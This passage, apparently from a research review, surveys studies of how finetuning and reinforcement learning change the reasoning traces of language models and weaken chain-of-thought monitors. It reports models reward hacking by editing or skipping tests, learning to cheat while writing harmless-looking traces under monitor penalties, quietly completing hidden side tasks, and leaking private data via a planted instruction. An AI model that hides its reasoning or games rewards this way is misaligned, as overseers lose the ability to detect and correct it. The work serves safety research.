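Elsewhere, most of the loss came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. If a model answers yes to the same question six times out of ten, the best possible guess is right only 60% of the time, whatever explanation the model gives. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled every answer ten times to find the highest NSG that any predictor could have reached. For Olmo3-7B, this maximum dropped from 73.0% to 47.1% in the worst case. In 8 of the 11 settings with a loss, the lower maximum explains more than half of it, assuming that the trained model would otherwise have kept the same fraction of its maximum. Across all 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated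 more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

The diabetes task is the clearest case. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and its traces identified glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for the diabetic group, about half for the prediabetic group and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still identified prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, so a reader comparing the traces before and after might notice nothing wrong. NSG on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

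NSG fell in 11 of the 15 settings, but L1 accounts for nine of the settings and eight of the falls. L1 also damaged the models most. Olmo3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 92% to between 65% and 75% at every length target, and with the 3,000-token target it wrote only about 1,400 tokens on average. ThinkPrune and GLP kept all three models at 90% or above, and NSG fell in three of their six settings. A third party who checks accuracy before using an adapter would probably discard the adapters that lowered it most.

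The results are less comforting when the two related questions get different answers. In these cases, the original models' traces already made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate than they were without any trace, and training lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. In one pair, two patients differ only in their genetic risk. The original Olmo3-7B answered no for the patient with low risk, and its trace set genetic risk aside and settled on glucose. It then answered yes for the patient with medium risk. All three predictors had guessed this second answer correctly without the first patient's trace, but guessed no after reading it. Such a trace misleads an overseer who wants to know what would change a model's answer, with or without efficiency training.

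### Monitors and shorter traces

The results look better for monitoring. In 13 of the 15 settings, Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added an influence to the prompt and had DeepSeek V4 Flash judge, from the trace alone, whether the influence had swayed the answer.

In the sycophancy test, the prompt revealed the user's preferences through a short profile or material such as emails. No finetuned model's g-mean² fell more than 0.08 below the original model's, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces tended to begin by discussing the user, for example "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects". Admitting this kind of influence takes only one sentence, so it still fit in the shorter traces.

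The other test used 150 medical exam questions with an added sentence that favoured a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but L1 with the 512-token target lowered every model's score by more than 0.2, including Qwen3-4B's from 0.87 to 0.62.

Short traces aren't necessarily hard to monitor. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. How much training had shortened a model's traces relative to the original was a better predictor (a correlation of 0.68). But the large drops all came from one method at its most extreme setting, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect is due to compression itself.

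The two models' traces failed in different ways. Among Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor classified 40% of traces as omitting the added sentence, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on clinical grounds, and these cases rose from 11% to 37%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had instructed the monitor to count such mentions as no influence. A more suspicious monitor could recover some of the loss for Qwen3-4B, though with more false alarms, but no monitor could recover information missing from Qwen3-8B's traces.

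Some of the trained models were also easier to influence. The sentence about colleagues raised the probability of the wrong answer by 21 percentage points in the original Qwen3-4B and by 31 in the version with the 512-token target. g-mean² doesn't measure this. An operator of that model would have more influenced answers to catch, and the monitor would catch a smaller share of them.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention an earlier study by MacDermott and colleagues (2025) in which penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability but taught models to reason in Chinese, presumably because the word count relied on spaces, which Chinese doesn't put between words.

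### Compression and conduct

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behavior of compressed models but didn't examine their traces. They compared each compressed model with its original on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, AgentHarm's multi-step tasks with harmful aims, exam questions in 29 languages, and FaithEval. FaithEval tests whether a model says so when the text it is given doesn't answer the question, not whether its trace is faithful.

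Two L1 versions of Qwen3-8B, released by L1's developers, responded safely to 58% and 59% of the harmful requests, down from 69%. They also completed 61% to 62% of the harmful agent tasks, up from 55.5%. Their multilingual accuracy and FaithEval scores rose. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, L1 hardly affected responses to harmful requests, but the model recognised only about 35% of unanswerable questions, down from 51%.

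Brevity itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Zeng and colleagues tried adding "Be concise." to the prompt, without any training. Safe responses from Qwen3-8B fell to 63%, yet the average length of its responses to these requests rose from 682 tokens to 880. They also trained their own LoRA adapter on pairs of responses in which the better one was also shorter. It shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 19.3% on two standard maths benchmarks, though traces on harder problems grew by about 5%. Safe responses fell by 3.8 points, which could easily be chance with 400 requests, while L1's 10-point drop is about three standard errors. On another 8-billion-parameter model, the same training raised safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%.

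Zeng and colleagues suggest that compression may overwrite safety training stored in the same weights, or that a shorter trace leaves less room to reconsider a harmful request. They tested neither explanation. A monitor's score and a model's behavior can change independently, so an adapter might leave g-mean² unchanged and still make the model produce more harmful responses for the monitor to handle.

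### Small models with nothing to hide

Nearly all of these experiments used models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and results for the few larger ones were mixed. Qwen3-14B lost its traces much as Qwen3-8B did. In Sheikh's experiments, a 35-billion-parameter model that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time was, if anything, more fragile than the 9B model. GPT-4 barely changed, though its traces had little influence to begin with. Nobody in these studies finetuned a model close in size to the trillion-parameter models that Tinker offers.

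The models also had no reason to deceive anyone. A model that defers to a doctor's colleagues has no stake in whether a monitor notices, so these results measure what a trace loses by accident. If a model did have something to hide, an empty trace after finetuning would look the same as a harmless one, and the operator would have no baseline to tell them apart. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which a model secretly pursues a second task while carrying out a long, ordinary job, but in preliminary runs even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough to evaluate.

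## Experiments that train models to control how they reason

The finetuners in those experiments wanted to teach the model a new skill or shorten its responses, and the reasoning trace changed as a side effect. Other finetuners want to change the trace itself. A company may need the reasoning in Spanish so that its staff can read it, in a fixed format that a program can check, or free of customers' names. The model has to follow instructions about its own reasoning, and most models are very bad at this. Monitoring researchers have mostly welcomed this weakness, because a model that can omit commas from its trace on request might also be able to omit a plan to cheat.

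### How badly models follow instructions about their reasoning

CoT-Control, which Chen and colleagues released in March 2026, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a graduate-level science question or a software repair, with one instruction about the reasoning trace. Typical instructions, according to OpenAI's summary *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, are to use only lowercase letters, add a given word to every sentence, or avoid keywords that would naturally come up in solving the problem. The score is the share of traces that comply.

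Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on following instructions about how to reason. They had evidently understood the instructions, since they often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, then kept failing. Telling a model that its reasoning was being monitored raised its score slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

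Models control their answers much better than their reasoning traces. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, measured the gap with 300 questions and six types of instruction, which covered the language of the reasoning, its length, a closing disclaimer, the JSON data format, capital letters and commas. They ran every question twice, once with the rule applied to the trace and once with the model required to write out its reasoning in the answer and follow the rule there. Across six open-weight models, average compliance was 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the answer. No model produced a trace in JSON or in all capitals, though GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in its answers 75% of the time when told to.

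Even 15.6% overstates how well models control their reasoning. Every model scored above 27% on the language instructions, but 14 of those 52 instructions asked for English, so a model that ignored them all and reasoned in English would have scored about 27%. GPT-OSS-120B's traces also stay under the word limit a fifth of the time without any instruction.

Longer reasoning lowers compliance on CoT-Control, probably partly because a longer trace has more chances to break the rule. If each sentence independently had a 95% chance of obeying the rule, a 10-sentence trace would comply 60% of the time and a 100-sentence trace 0.6% of the time. Kwon and colleagues found less compliance on harder problems even after adjusting for length, so length doesn't fully explain the differences in compliance.

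Larger models scored somewhat higher on controllability in the two open-weight families that OpenAI compared, though the gains tapered off. Reinforcement learning (RL) lowered controllability. The score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten during RL on mathematics. This may not hold for the largest models. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) cites a later OpenAI study in which controllability rose during RL in the company's Astra-class models.

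OpenAI calls a low score "a feature, not a bug". Kwon and colleagues treat it as a defect and set out to fix it, because a user who could dictate the form of the reasoning could also check it with a program.

### Finetuning on a few hundred examples

Kwon and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples of compliant reasoning. Compliance on ReasonIF rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. The training examples used the same six types of instruction as the test, so the model may have learned to follow only those six types rather than to control its reasoning in general.

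In an April 2026 METR research note, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh tested whether such training carries over to other instructions. They trained rank-32 adapters for GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each model's own traces, edited to follow ReasonIF's instructions. After 240 training examples, average compliance on 900 CoT-Control questions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

Those 240 examples contained between 100,000 and 300,000 tokens. At Tinker's July 2026 rate for Qwen3-8B, training on them would cost at most 13 cents.

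The two benchmarks overlap slightly because both include an instruction to write in capitals. Excluding that instruction reduces the average gain from 5.9 points to 5.0. The benchmarks also have a similar structure, so CoT-Control may be a less independent test than it looks. The gains were larger for the GPT-OSS models than for the Qwen models and varied widely between instructions. The models improved most at writing in a given case, avoiding particular words and adding set sentences. The experiment covered only single questions, not long agent tasks, and Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh did not test whether monitors performed worse on the finetuned models.

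The sample traces suggest that either answer is possible. One instruction told GPT-OSS-120B to put the word "meow" between all the words of its reasoning. The original model considered doing so but never started. The finetuned model did it and scored a point for control, but its trace contained none of the coherent reasoning that makes control dangerous. In another case, GPT-OSS-20B had to solve a problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without using the word "uncertainty". It succeeded both before and after finetuning by not naming the principle. A monitor that knew some physics could presumably have followed the reasoning easily.

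Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh think that 240 examples are too few to teach a new skill, and that the training brought out an ability the models already had. They admit that a frontier developer is unlikely to train for controllability directly, but they worry that training could accidentally push models toward it. They note that scores rose over three successive OpenAI models for reasons that OpenAI seemed unsure about. A third party could also push a model this way, even if its training data contained no instructions about reasoning. Yong and colleagues report that in the OpenAI study of Astra-class models, models finetuned on the traces of a more controllable teacher became more controllable themselves. Finetuning on a stronger model's traces is among the most common ways to train a cheap reasoning model.

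### Reasoning in character

Yong and colleagues ran the missing test of monitorability. They took up to 15,000 maths problems that gpt-oss-20b had solved correctly and had another model rewrite each reasoning trace in the voice of a different character, such as an actuary at a public library. The rewrites were meant to keep the mathematics intact. They then finetuned gpt-oss-20b to reason in these voices on request. No training example involved a monitor or anything to hide. A company that wanted its assistant to reason in a house style might assemble similar data.

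Yong and colleagues varied LoRA rank, among other settings, so they were training adapters. They applied the same recipe to Kimi-K2.6, a later version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, presumably also with an adapter.

Learning to reason in character also improved the model's control over unrelated features of its reasoning. It became much better at avoiding given words, writing in a given case and repeating set sentences, and versions of it complied with 22% to 23% of CoT-Control's instructions. With about 1,000 examples each, persona training also gave gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B more control than direct training on instructions about reasoning had, and Yong and colleagues do not know why.

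To measure monitorability, the researchers put two tasks in one prompt, such as a maths problem and a small file-system job. The monitor, GPT-5.5, received the first task and the model's reasoning trace, but not the second task, and had to judge whether the model was working on something else. Only runs in which the model completed the second task counted towards the true positive rate. Averaged over the tests, g-mean² was 0.94 for the original gpt-oss-20b and 0.68 for the persona-trained version.

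The monitor's threshold for flagging a trace was set separately for each model to give 5% false alarms on a calibration set. If that rate held in the test, the monitor caught about 99% of the original model's side tasks and about 72% of the persona-trained model's. When the prompt also told the models to conceal their work on the side task, the persona-trained model's monitorability fell much further, while the original model's changed relatively little.

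The drop from 0.94 to 0.68 is the more relevant result for ordinary finetuning, because the prompt stated both tasks openly and the model had no reason to conceal anything. In one pair of runs, each model had to write a script that added the numbers from 1 to 100 and also saved a line of text to a file of secrets. Both scripts worked. The original model's trace discussed the line of text, while the persona-trained model's trace contained only a few terse notes about the script and the sum. Saving a line of text takes no reasoning, so a model would mention it only out of a habit of thinking out loud, which the training had weakened.

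Persona training also shortened the traces, but the persona-trained model was harder to monitor even when Yong and colleagues compared traces of similar length. It also scored lower on two of OpenAI's intervention evaluations, though shorter traces account for part of that difference. Giving GPT-5.5 much more time to reason about the science traces raised some scores but didn't close the gap.

### Tasks that stayed visible

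If persona training had removed only the habit of disclosure, side tasks that need written reasoning should still appear in that reasoning. Yong and colleagues tested this using physics problems as the side task. They had the model attempt each problem 20 times without written reasoning, and it never solved 75 of them and solved the other 50 at least once. The persona-trained model's g-mean² was 0.16 below the original model's on the problems solved at least once, and 0.07 below on the problems never solved. When the side task was a hard programming problem from the Codeforces competitions, monitors did well with both models.

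This fits the distinction that Korbak and colleagues drew between necessity and disclosure, and it supports the guess that a cheap adapter removes disclosure more easily than necessity. The reassurance is limited, though, because twenty failures in a row show only that a model can't reliably solve a problem without reasoning today. Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models can do without written reasoning has doubled about every year. Many harmful acts, such as copying a password to the wrong place, are already short and simple.

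Kimi-K2.6 was capable enough for SHADE-Arena, where smaller models had failed the hidden side tasks. Yong and colleagues ran it in 17 of the benchmark's environments. Without an instruction to conceal, the persona-trained model's monitorability approached 1.0 in its longer successful runs and was lower in shorter ones. The original model's monitorability stayed near the maximum at all lengths, but few of its successful runs were short. The comparison is therefore weakest for short runs, where the persona-trained model was hardest to monitor.

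The monitor in these agent runs saw only the reasoning, because Yong and colleagues had removed the text of the tool calls, through which a model acts on its environment. An operator would normally see the tool calls too, and a command to delete someone's email looks suspicious whatever the reasoning contains.

### The cost in accuracy, and prompts that ask for openness

After the first version of persona training, gpt-oss-20b solved only 1.33% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Yong and colleagues then tried up to 500 combinations of training settings, which raised accuracy to 43.33%, still below the original model's, and slightly increased control. Someone finetuning on a small budget would be unlikely to run such a search, and would probably notice how badly the first version did at mathematics. The loss of accuracy doesn't explain the loss of monitorability, because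 monitorability was measured only on completed side tasks, and the two models completed similar shares of these on the maths tests (35% and 32%).

A more controllable model should also be better at following instructions to be open. Yong and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked the persona-trained model to write out its reasoning about the side task separately, or to state whether a hint had influenced its answer. Monitorability improved on most tests. It returned to about the original model's level on science questions with hints, and exceeded that level on another intervention test. It fell slightly on a test of whether stored facts about a user had swayed the model's advice, where scores were already high.

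If a deployer installs an adapter and finds its traces uninformative, adding a line to the system prompt is about the easiest fix. But these prompts specified what kind of thing to disclose, which an operator looking for an unknown problem can't do. Yong and colleagues add that the results don't establish a reliable defence against an adversarial model. The persona-trained model disclosed its side task when asked, but an adversarial model could ignore the request or comply selectively.

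### Whether controllability predicts monitorability

OpenAI suggests using controllability tests as an early warning that models are learning to shape or hide their reasoning. These tests would be convenient for checking adapters, because a program can score whether a model followed most of the instructions, without anyone establishing what influenced its answer. The tests work as a warning only if controllability tracks monitorability, and the evidence for that is mixed.

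Part of the problem, Van Deventer and colleagues found, is that models such as Qwen3-32B open their reasoning with "Okay" whatever their instructions. That first word already breaks an instruction to write in capitals or to number every sentence. In four tasks of this kind, about 98% of the failing traces broke the rule at the first word. The instruction made compliant openings more likely, but their combined probability stayed below 0.25% on average.

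The models could often follow the instruction once they were past the opening of the trace. Van Deventer and colleagues supplied one compliant token at the start of Qwen3-32B's trace and let the model continue. Compliance with an instruction to reason in Spanish rose from 4% to 88%, and with an instruction to number sentences from 0% to 79%. Compliance with an instruction to avoid a certain word, which doesn't depend on the opening, did not improve (25% without the token and 23% with it).

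This may explain why training on 240 examples had such a large effect in METR's experiment. Traces edited into capitals or another language start differently from the model's own, so training on them should quickly change how the model begins its reasoning. This can't be the full explanation, because the models also got better at avoiding certain words. Van Deventer and colleagues also did not run the opening-token test on the GPT-OSS models, which improved most.

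Adding things to a trace or changing its style also seems to be a different skill from leaving things out. Across twelve models, scores on the six addition and style tasks were correlated with each other (0.61 on average), as were scores on the two omission tasks (0.74). The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29. A single controllability score averages over both groups, although overseers should worry about omission.

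Even the ability to omit things predicts monitorability poorly. On science questions with hints, its correlations with monitorability were −0.35 and −0.13, which are weak, though in the expected direction. GLM-5.2 was the best of the twelve models at both avoiding a word (57%) and avoiding the first person (81%), yet it scored a respectable 0.75 for monitorability on those questions. Kimi-K2-Thinking never avoided the word and scored 0.39. These scores are noisy, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.16, but they make a tight link seem unlikely.

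Comparing different models is a weak test because they differ in much besides control. Yong and colleagues compared one model before and after persona training, which is stronger evidence that this training lowers monitorability. But the training also changed the length and style of the reasoning and made it less accurate, so the comparison is weaker evidence that controllability was the cause. Controllability predicted obfuscation in models that Haskins and colleagues (2026) trained on documents about monitoring, though some kinds of control, such as changing letter case, did not.

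A jump in controllability is therefore a good reason to measure an adapter's monitorability directly, but a low controllability score doesn't justify skipping that measurement. The persona-trained gpt-oss-20b still broke more than three quarters of CoT-Control's instructions, yet the monitor missed over a quarter of its side tasks.

### Keeping personal data out of the trace

Protecting privacy is a legitimate reason for finetuners to want control over reasoning. A prompt may contain passwords, addresses or medical details, and reasoning models tend to copy them into the trace even when the prompt forbids it. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Green and colleagues that found violation rates between 19% and 78%. Green and colleagues also showed that an instruction planted in the model's input can make it repeat the trace in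 its answer, so hiding the trace from users doesn't protect the data.

Writing out the reasoning seems in itself to make models disclose more personal data. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put eleven kinds of mock personal data in prompts to six models, then asked the models for the data. The models disclosed it in 52.3% of cases when they answered directly and in 86.3% when they reasoned step by step. The requests were explicit, so models would presumably leak less in ordinary conversations.

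Puerto and colleagues treated the leaks as a failure to follow instructions. They trained rank-8 adapters for six models on 1,000 to 3,000 examples that taught the models to follow instructions about the format, style and type of their reasoning. None of the examples concerned privacy. The adapter that gave the most control over the reasoning trace made the model worse at following instructions in its answers, so they used one adapter for the trace and swapped in another for the answer. Training on 1,000 examples took 3 to 28 minutes on one GPU, depending on the model.

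They tested the result on PasswordEval, where the model guards a secret that only a user with the right password may see, and on PEEP, a set of real conversations with chatbots. In both, they prompted the model not to repeat private data in its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of private data kept out of the reasoning, and accuracy on maths problems with instructions attached, before and after training.

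| Model | PasswordEval: kept out of trace | PEEP: kept out of trace | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 → 22 | 19 → 42 | 28 → 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 → 45 | 14 → 61 | 41 → 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 → 79 | 20 → 54 | 41 → 23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12 → 90 | 18 → 86 | 45 → 28 |
| Phi 4, 3.8B | 12 → 54 | 17 → 73 | 35 → 20 |
| Phi 4, 14B | 75 → 92 | 0 → 72 | 41 → 26 |

The privacy gains are large for every model but the smallest, but so are the losses in mathematical performance. Performance on PasswordEval itself suffered less, and Qwen3-14B gave the secret to users with the right password more often after training (83%) than before (73%). This trade-off might be acceptable for customer service, but it would not be for work that needs long calculations.

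With one of the adapters, Qwen3-8B left the trace empty in more than half of the 2,062 PEEP conversations. Puerto and colleagues excluded these responses from the privacy calculation, so the privacy scores don't reflect the problem. They attribute malformed outputs mainly to compressing the models to 4 bits per weight. But the original Qwen3-8B was compressed in the same way and left no trace empty on PEEP, so the finetuning must have contributed. A monitor would have no reasoning to read in these responses, as with the empty traces that Twist and colleagues found after training on chemistry answers.

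Privacy and oversight conflict less than they might seem to. A monitor that checks whether a model misused a credit card needs to detect that the model used the card, but hardly ever needs the card number. People whose data pass through the system can also fairly object to monitoring, because every monitor or human reviewer that reads the raw trace, and every log that stores it, is another place the data can leak from.

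Sometimes, however, a monitor needs the personal details that a privacy rule would keep out of the trace. One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a stored fact about the user influenced the model's advice, and a model that follows a strict privacy rule can't name that fact in its trace. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' sycophancy test, short traces stayed easy to monitor because they opened with a remark about the user's politics, which a privacy rule might forbid.

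The training also covers far more than privacy. Puerto and colleagues chose general instructions so that the model would obey any privacy rule, and the same ability would presumably help it obey a rule to leave out something an overseer needs. Some of their examples asked for reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein or Jack Sparrow, which is close to the persona training that lowered gpt-oss-20b's monitorability. They knew of the danger to monitoring and avoided reinforcement learning partly for that reason. The persona experiment shows that supervised finetuning can reduce monitorability too, but neither team measured the monitorability of the privacy-trained models.

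A deployer can avoid part of the conflict by leaving the model's reasoning alone and filtering the trace afterwards. Ahrend and colleagues tested four filters for personal data that work outside the model, from simple pattern matching to a second language model acting as judge. None was best for every model, but such a filter can run after the monitor has read the raw trace and before anyone stores or displays it. This suits a deployer who runs both the model and the monitor. If another company runs the monitor, the deployer has to send it the raw trace, including the personal data.

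## Experiments with rewards, penalties and documents about monitoring

Supervised finetuning changes a model's reasoning through example traces, which may be empty. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own traces, which the trainer may never read. A third party who finetunes with RL usually supplies the reward as a short program or as instructions to a grading model, and a small mistake in either can put pressure on the reasoning. Finetuning on documents can have a similar effect without any reward if the documents teach the model that somebody reads its traces.

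### Penalties on the trace

An OpenAI experiment made developers wary of penalising traces. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI monitored its most advanced model of the time while training it on coding tasks. The model was rewarded for making a set of tests pass, and it found two ways to do this without writing working code. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring.

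A simple text search could find both hacks afterwards, so Baker and colleagues could count how many a monitor had caught. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 60% when it saw only the monitored model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning. The share of its alarms that matched one of the two hacks was similar either way (81% and 77%).

Baker and colleagues tested using such a monitor's alarms as a penalty while training a less advanced model to repair small codebases until their tests passed. The model could edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited this. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. Without a penalty, the model cheated increasingly often during training. By the end, GPT-4o, now reading only the traces, caught nearly all of the cheating because they had become more explicit about what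 the model was doing.

Early in training, the model with the penalty became more capable than the one trained without it and cheated no more often. Later, it cheated at a significant rate while writing traces that looked harmless.

An attempt that cheats without writing about it passes the tests and avoids the penalty, so once the model happens to produce a few of these, training makes them more common. An attempt that cheats and writes about it also passes the tests but incurs the penalty, while an honest attempt avoids the penalty but may fail the tests.

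The early improvement makes this hard to notice, because the monitor raises fewer alarms whether the model is cheating less or disclosing less. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend accepting a "monitorability tax", meaning a slightly weaker or more expensive model, to avoid putting training pressure on the trace. They also suspect that repairing only the flaws a monitor finds could gradually favour hacks that it misses, though they had seen no evidence of this. The same worry would apply to a finetuner who uses a monitor to filter training examples.

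OpenAI ran these experiments on its own models, but outsiders can run similar ones. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on programming problems with a loophole and penalised it when a monitor detected reasoning about the loophole. In runs of 150 training steps, the model learned to exploit the loophole undetected.

### Two accidents

Google accidentally applied a penalty of this kind in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning. According to a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the traces over the course of training, while signs of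 hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google also did a comparable run after it stopped showing the traces to the grader, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. RL alone might have changed the traces, so this comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks.

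The 61% figure is easy to misread. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there are 126 at the end. Silent hacks rise from 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks fall only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would conclude that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had actually risen by a quarter. At the end of training, a monitor that read the traces properly would still find open discussion of nearly two thirds of the hacks.

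OpenAI also accidentally graded reasoning traces, but found less damage. The grading occurred in some RL runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear fall in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the accident would otherwise have raised. The two accidents may differ mainly in how much pressure reached the traces. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the traces would make them less informative, and aims to avoid grading them.

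A third party could easily make the same mistake. The simplest reward function receives the model's whole response, including the trace. If it deducts points for a banned phrase, an unprofessional tone or a mention of tampering with tests, it penalises the trace as well as the answer. A grading model may do this even if its instructions don't mention reasoning. The finetuner can prevent this by removing the trace before grading, which takes a line or two of code, but that doesn't remove all the pressure on the trace.

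### How a reward for the answer reaches the trace

RL of the common kind samples several attempts at each prompt and compares their rewards. Suppose attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the average for the prompt is $\bar R$. The attempt's advantage is $A_i = R_i - \bar R$. Training then changes the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \left[\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{trace}} \nabla \log p(z_{i,t}) + \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{output}} \nabla \log p(z_{i,t})\right]$$

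where $z_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ and $p(z_{i,t})$ is its probability given everything before it. A positive advantage makes all the tokens of an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Even if the grader sees only the output, the same $A_i$ multiplies the tokens of the trace.

Suppose a company penalises answers that mention a competitor. Half of the model's reasoning traces discuss the competitor, and these lead to acceptable answers 50% of the time, compared with 70% for the other traces. If an acceptable answer earns 1 point and any other answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. Traces that discuss the competitor then have an average advantage (reward minus the average reward) of −0.1, and the others have +0.1. Training will make the model discuss the competitor less in its reasoning, even though the company grades only the answers.

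*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) identified this as one of two ways in which penalties on outputs can obscure traces. The other is the spillover that Korbak and colleagues had warned about. The same weights generate both the trace and the output, so a model that learns to produce harmless-looking outputs may start to produce harmless-looking traces as well. This could happen even if the update excluded the trace tokens.

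To counter the effect of the shared advantage, they applied the output penalty only to the output tokens, while the task reward still trained the whole response. They also had one model write the trace and another write the output, to counter the effect of the shared weights. These changes gave a better trade-off between monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

Both remedies look feasible for someone training adapters. Restricting the penalty requires a mask, similar to the one Twist and colleagues used to protect traces in supervised finetuning, and a training service that exposes the loss for each token. The separate weights could be separate adapters on one base model. Puerto and colleagues already switched adapters between the trace and the answer, though for a different reason. But a finetuner who doesn't know about the problem won't use either remedy, and penalties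 on outputs are an ordinary part of customising a model.

### Rewards that contradict the prompt

An output reward can harm monitorability more when it favours something other than what the prompt requests. Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested this in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained two versions each of gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same prompts, one with a reward that matched the prompt and one with a reward that favoured a different behaviour.

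The experiments used three tasks. In one, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward favoured responses that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward favoured the one from a Gemini model over the one from a Claude model. In the third, a programming task, the faulty reward favoured solutions that passed some of the tests but not all. These faulty rewards imitate known flaws in real training, such as graders that give long answers higher scores and incomplete test suites.

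The models trained with the faulty rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt and the trace and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the hacks. The g-mean² averaged 0.13, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, because the monitor rarely flagged anything.

The traces mostly still discussed the task as the prompt described it. On the word-limit task, models reasoned about how to stay within the limit and then wrote responses up to three times as long as it allowed. On the programming task, some models wrote almost no reasoning. Yan and Hewitt attribute these results to models reasoning about what is in their prompt, which did not describe the reward.

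This seems to contradict Baker and colleagues, whose model became more open about cheating when nothing penalised its traces. The results probably differ because tampering with tests takes planning. The model has to find the tests, see that it can change them and decide how. Writing too many words or adding a few tenths to one side's score takes no planning, so RL can teach the model to do it without reasoning about it first. That would fit the distinction between load-bearing reasoning and mere disclosure. The programming results fit it less well, since writing a program that passes only some of the tests might also take some planning.

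An operator could catch an overlong response with a word counter, without reading the trace. The biased judge is more worrying because any one of its scores could look reasonable, and the bias shows up only across many comparisons. The traces also revealed least on this task, with g-mean² between 0.01 and 0.04.

The programming scores varied widely between repeated runs. For gpt-oss-20b, the g-mean² averaged 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.27. The same recipe can therefore produce a fairly monitorable model in one run and an unmonitorable one in the next, so a finetuner could not rely on a check of one run to judge another.

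The faulty rewards were also more perverse than most real ones. The programming task gave no reward for a fully correct solution, whereas a test suite with gaps normally rewards correct programs as well as some wrong ones. Real errors would probably produce fewer hacks, but it is unclear whether those hacks would show up more often in the traces.

This may be the easiest way for a third party to damage a trace with RL by accident. It requires only a reward that doesn't quite measure what the finetuner wants. The finetuner doesn't have to penalize the reasoning, have access to it or want to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt trained rank-32 adapters on Tinker, with settings that imply about 15,000 to 100,000 attempts per run, depending on the task. At 1,000 tokens per attempt and Tinker's July 2026 rate for Qwen3-8B, the training charge would be $7 to $45, though prices for these models differ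 and generating the attempts costs extra.

### Rewards for correct answers

Even an accurate reward doesn't ensure that a model's reasoning affects its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained small chat models to reason before answering and rewarded them only for correct answers. Their main results come from Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including geometry, number puzzles and matrix operations.

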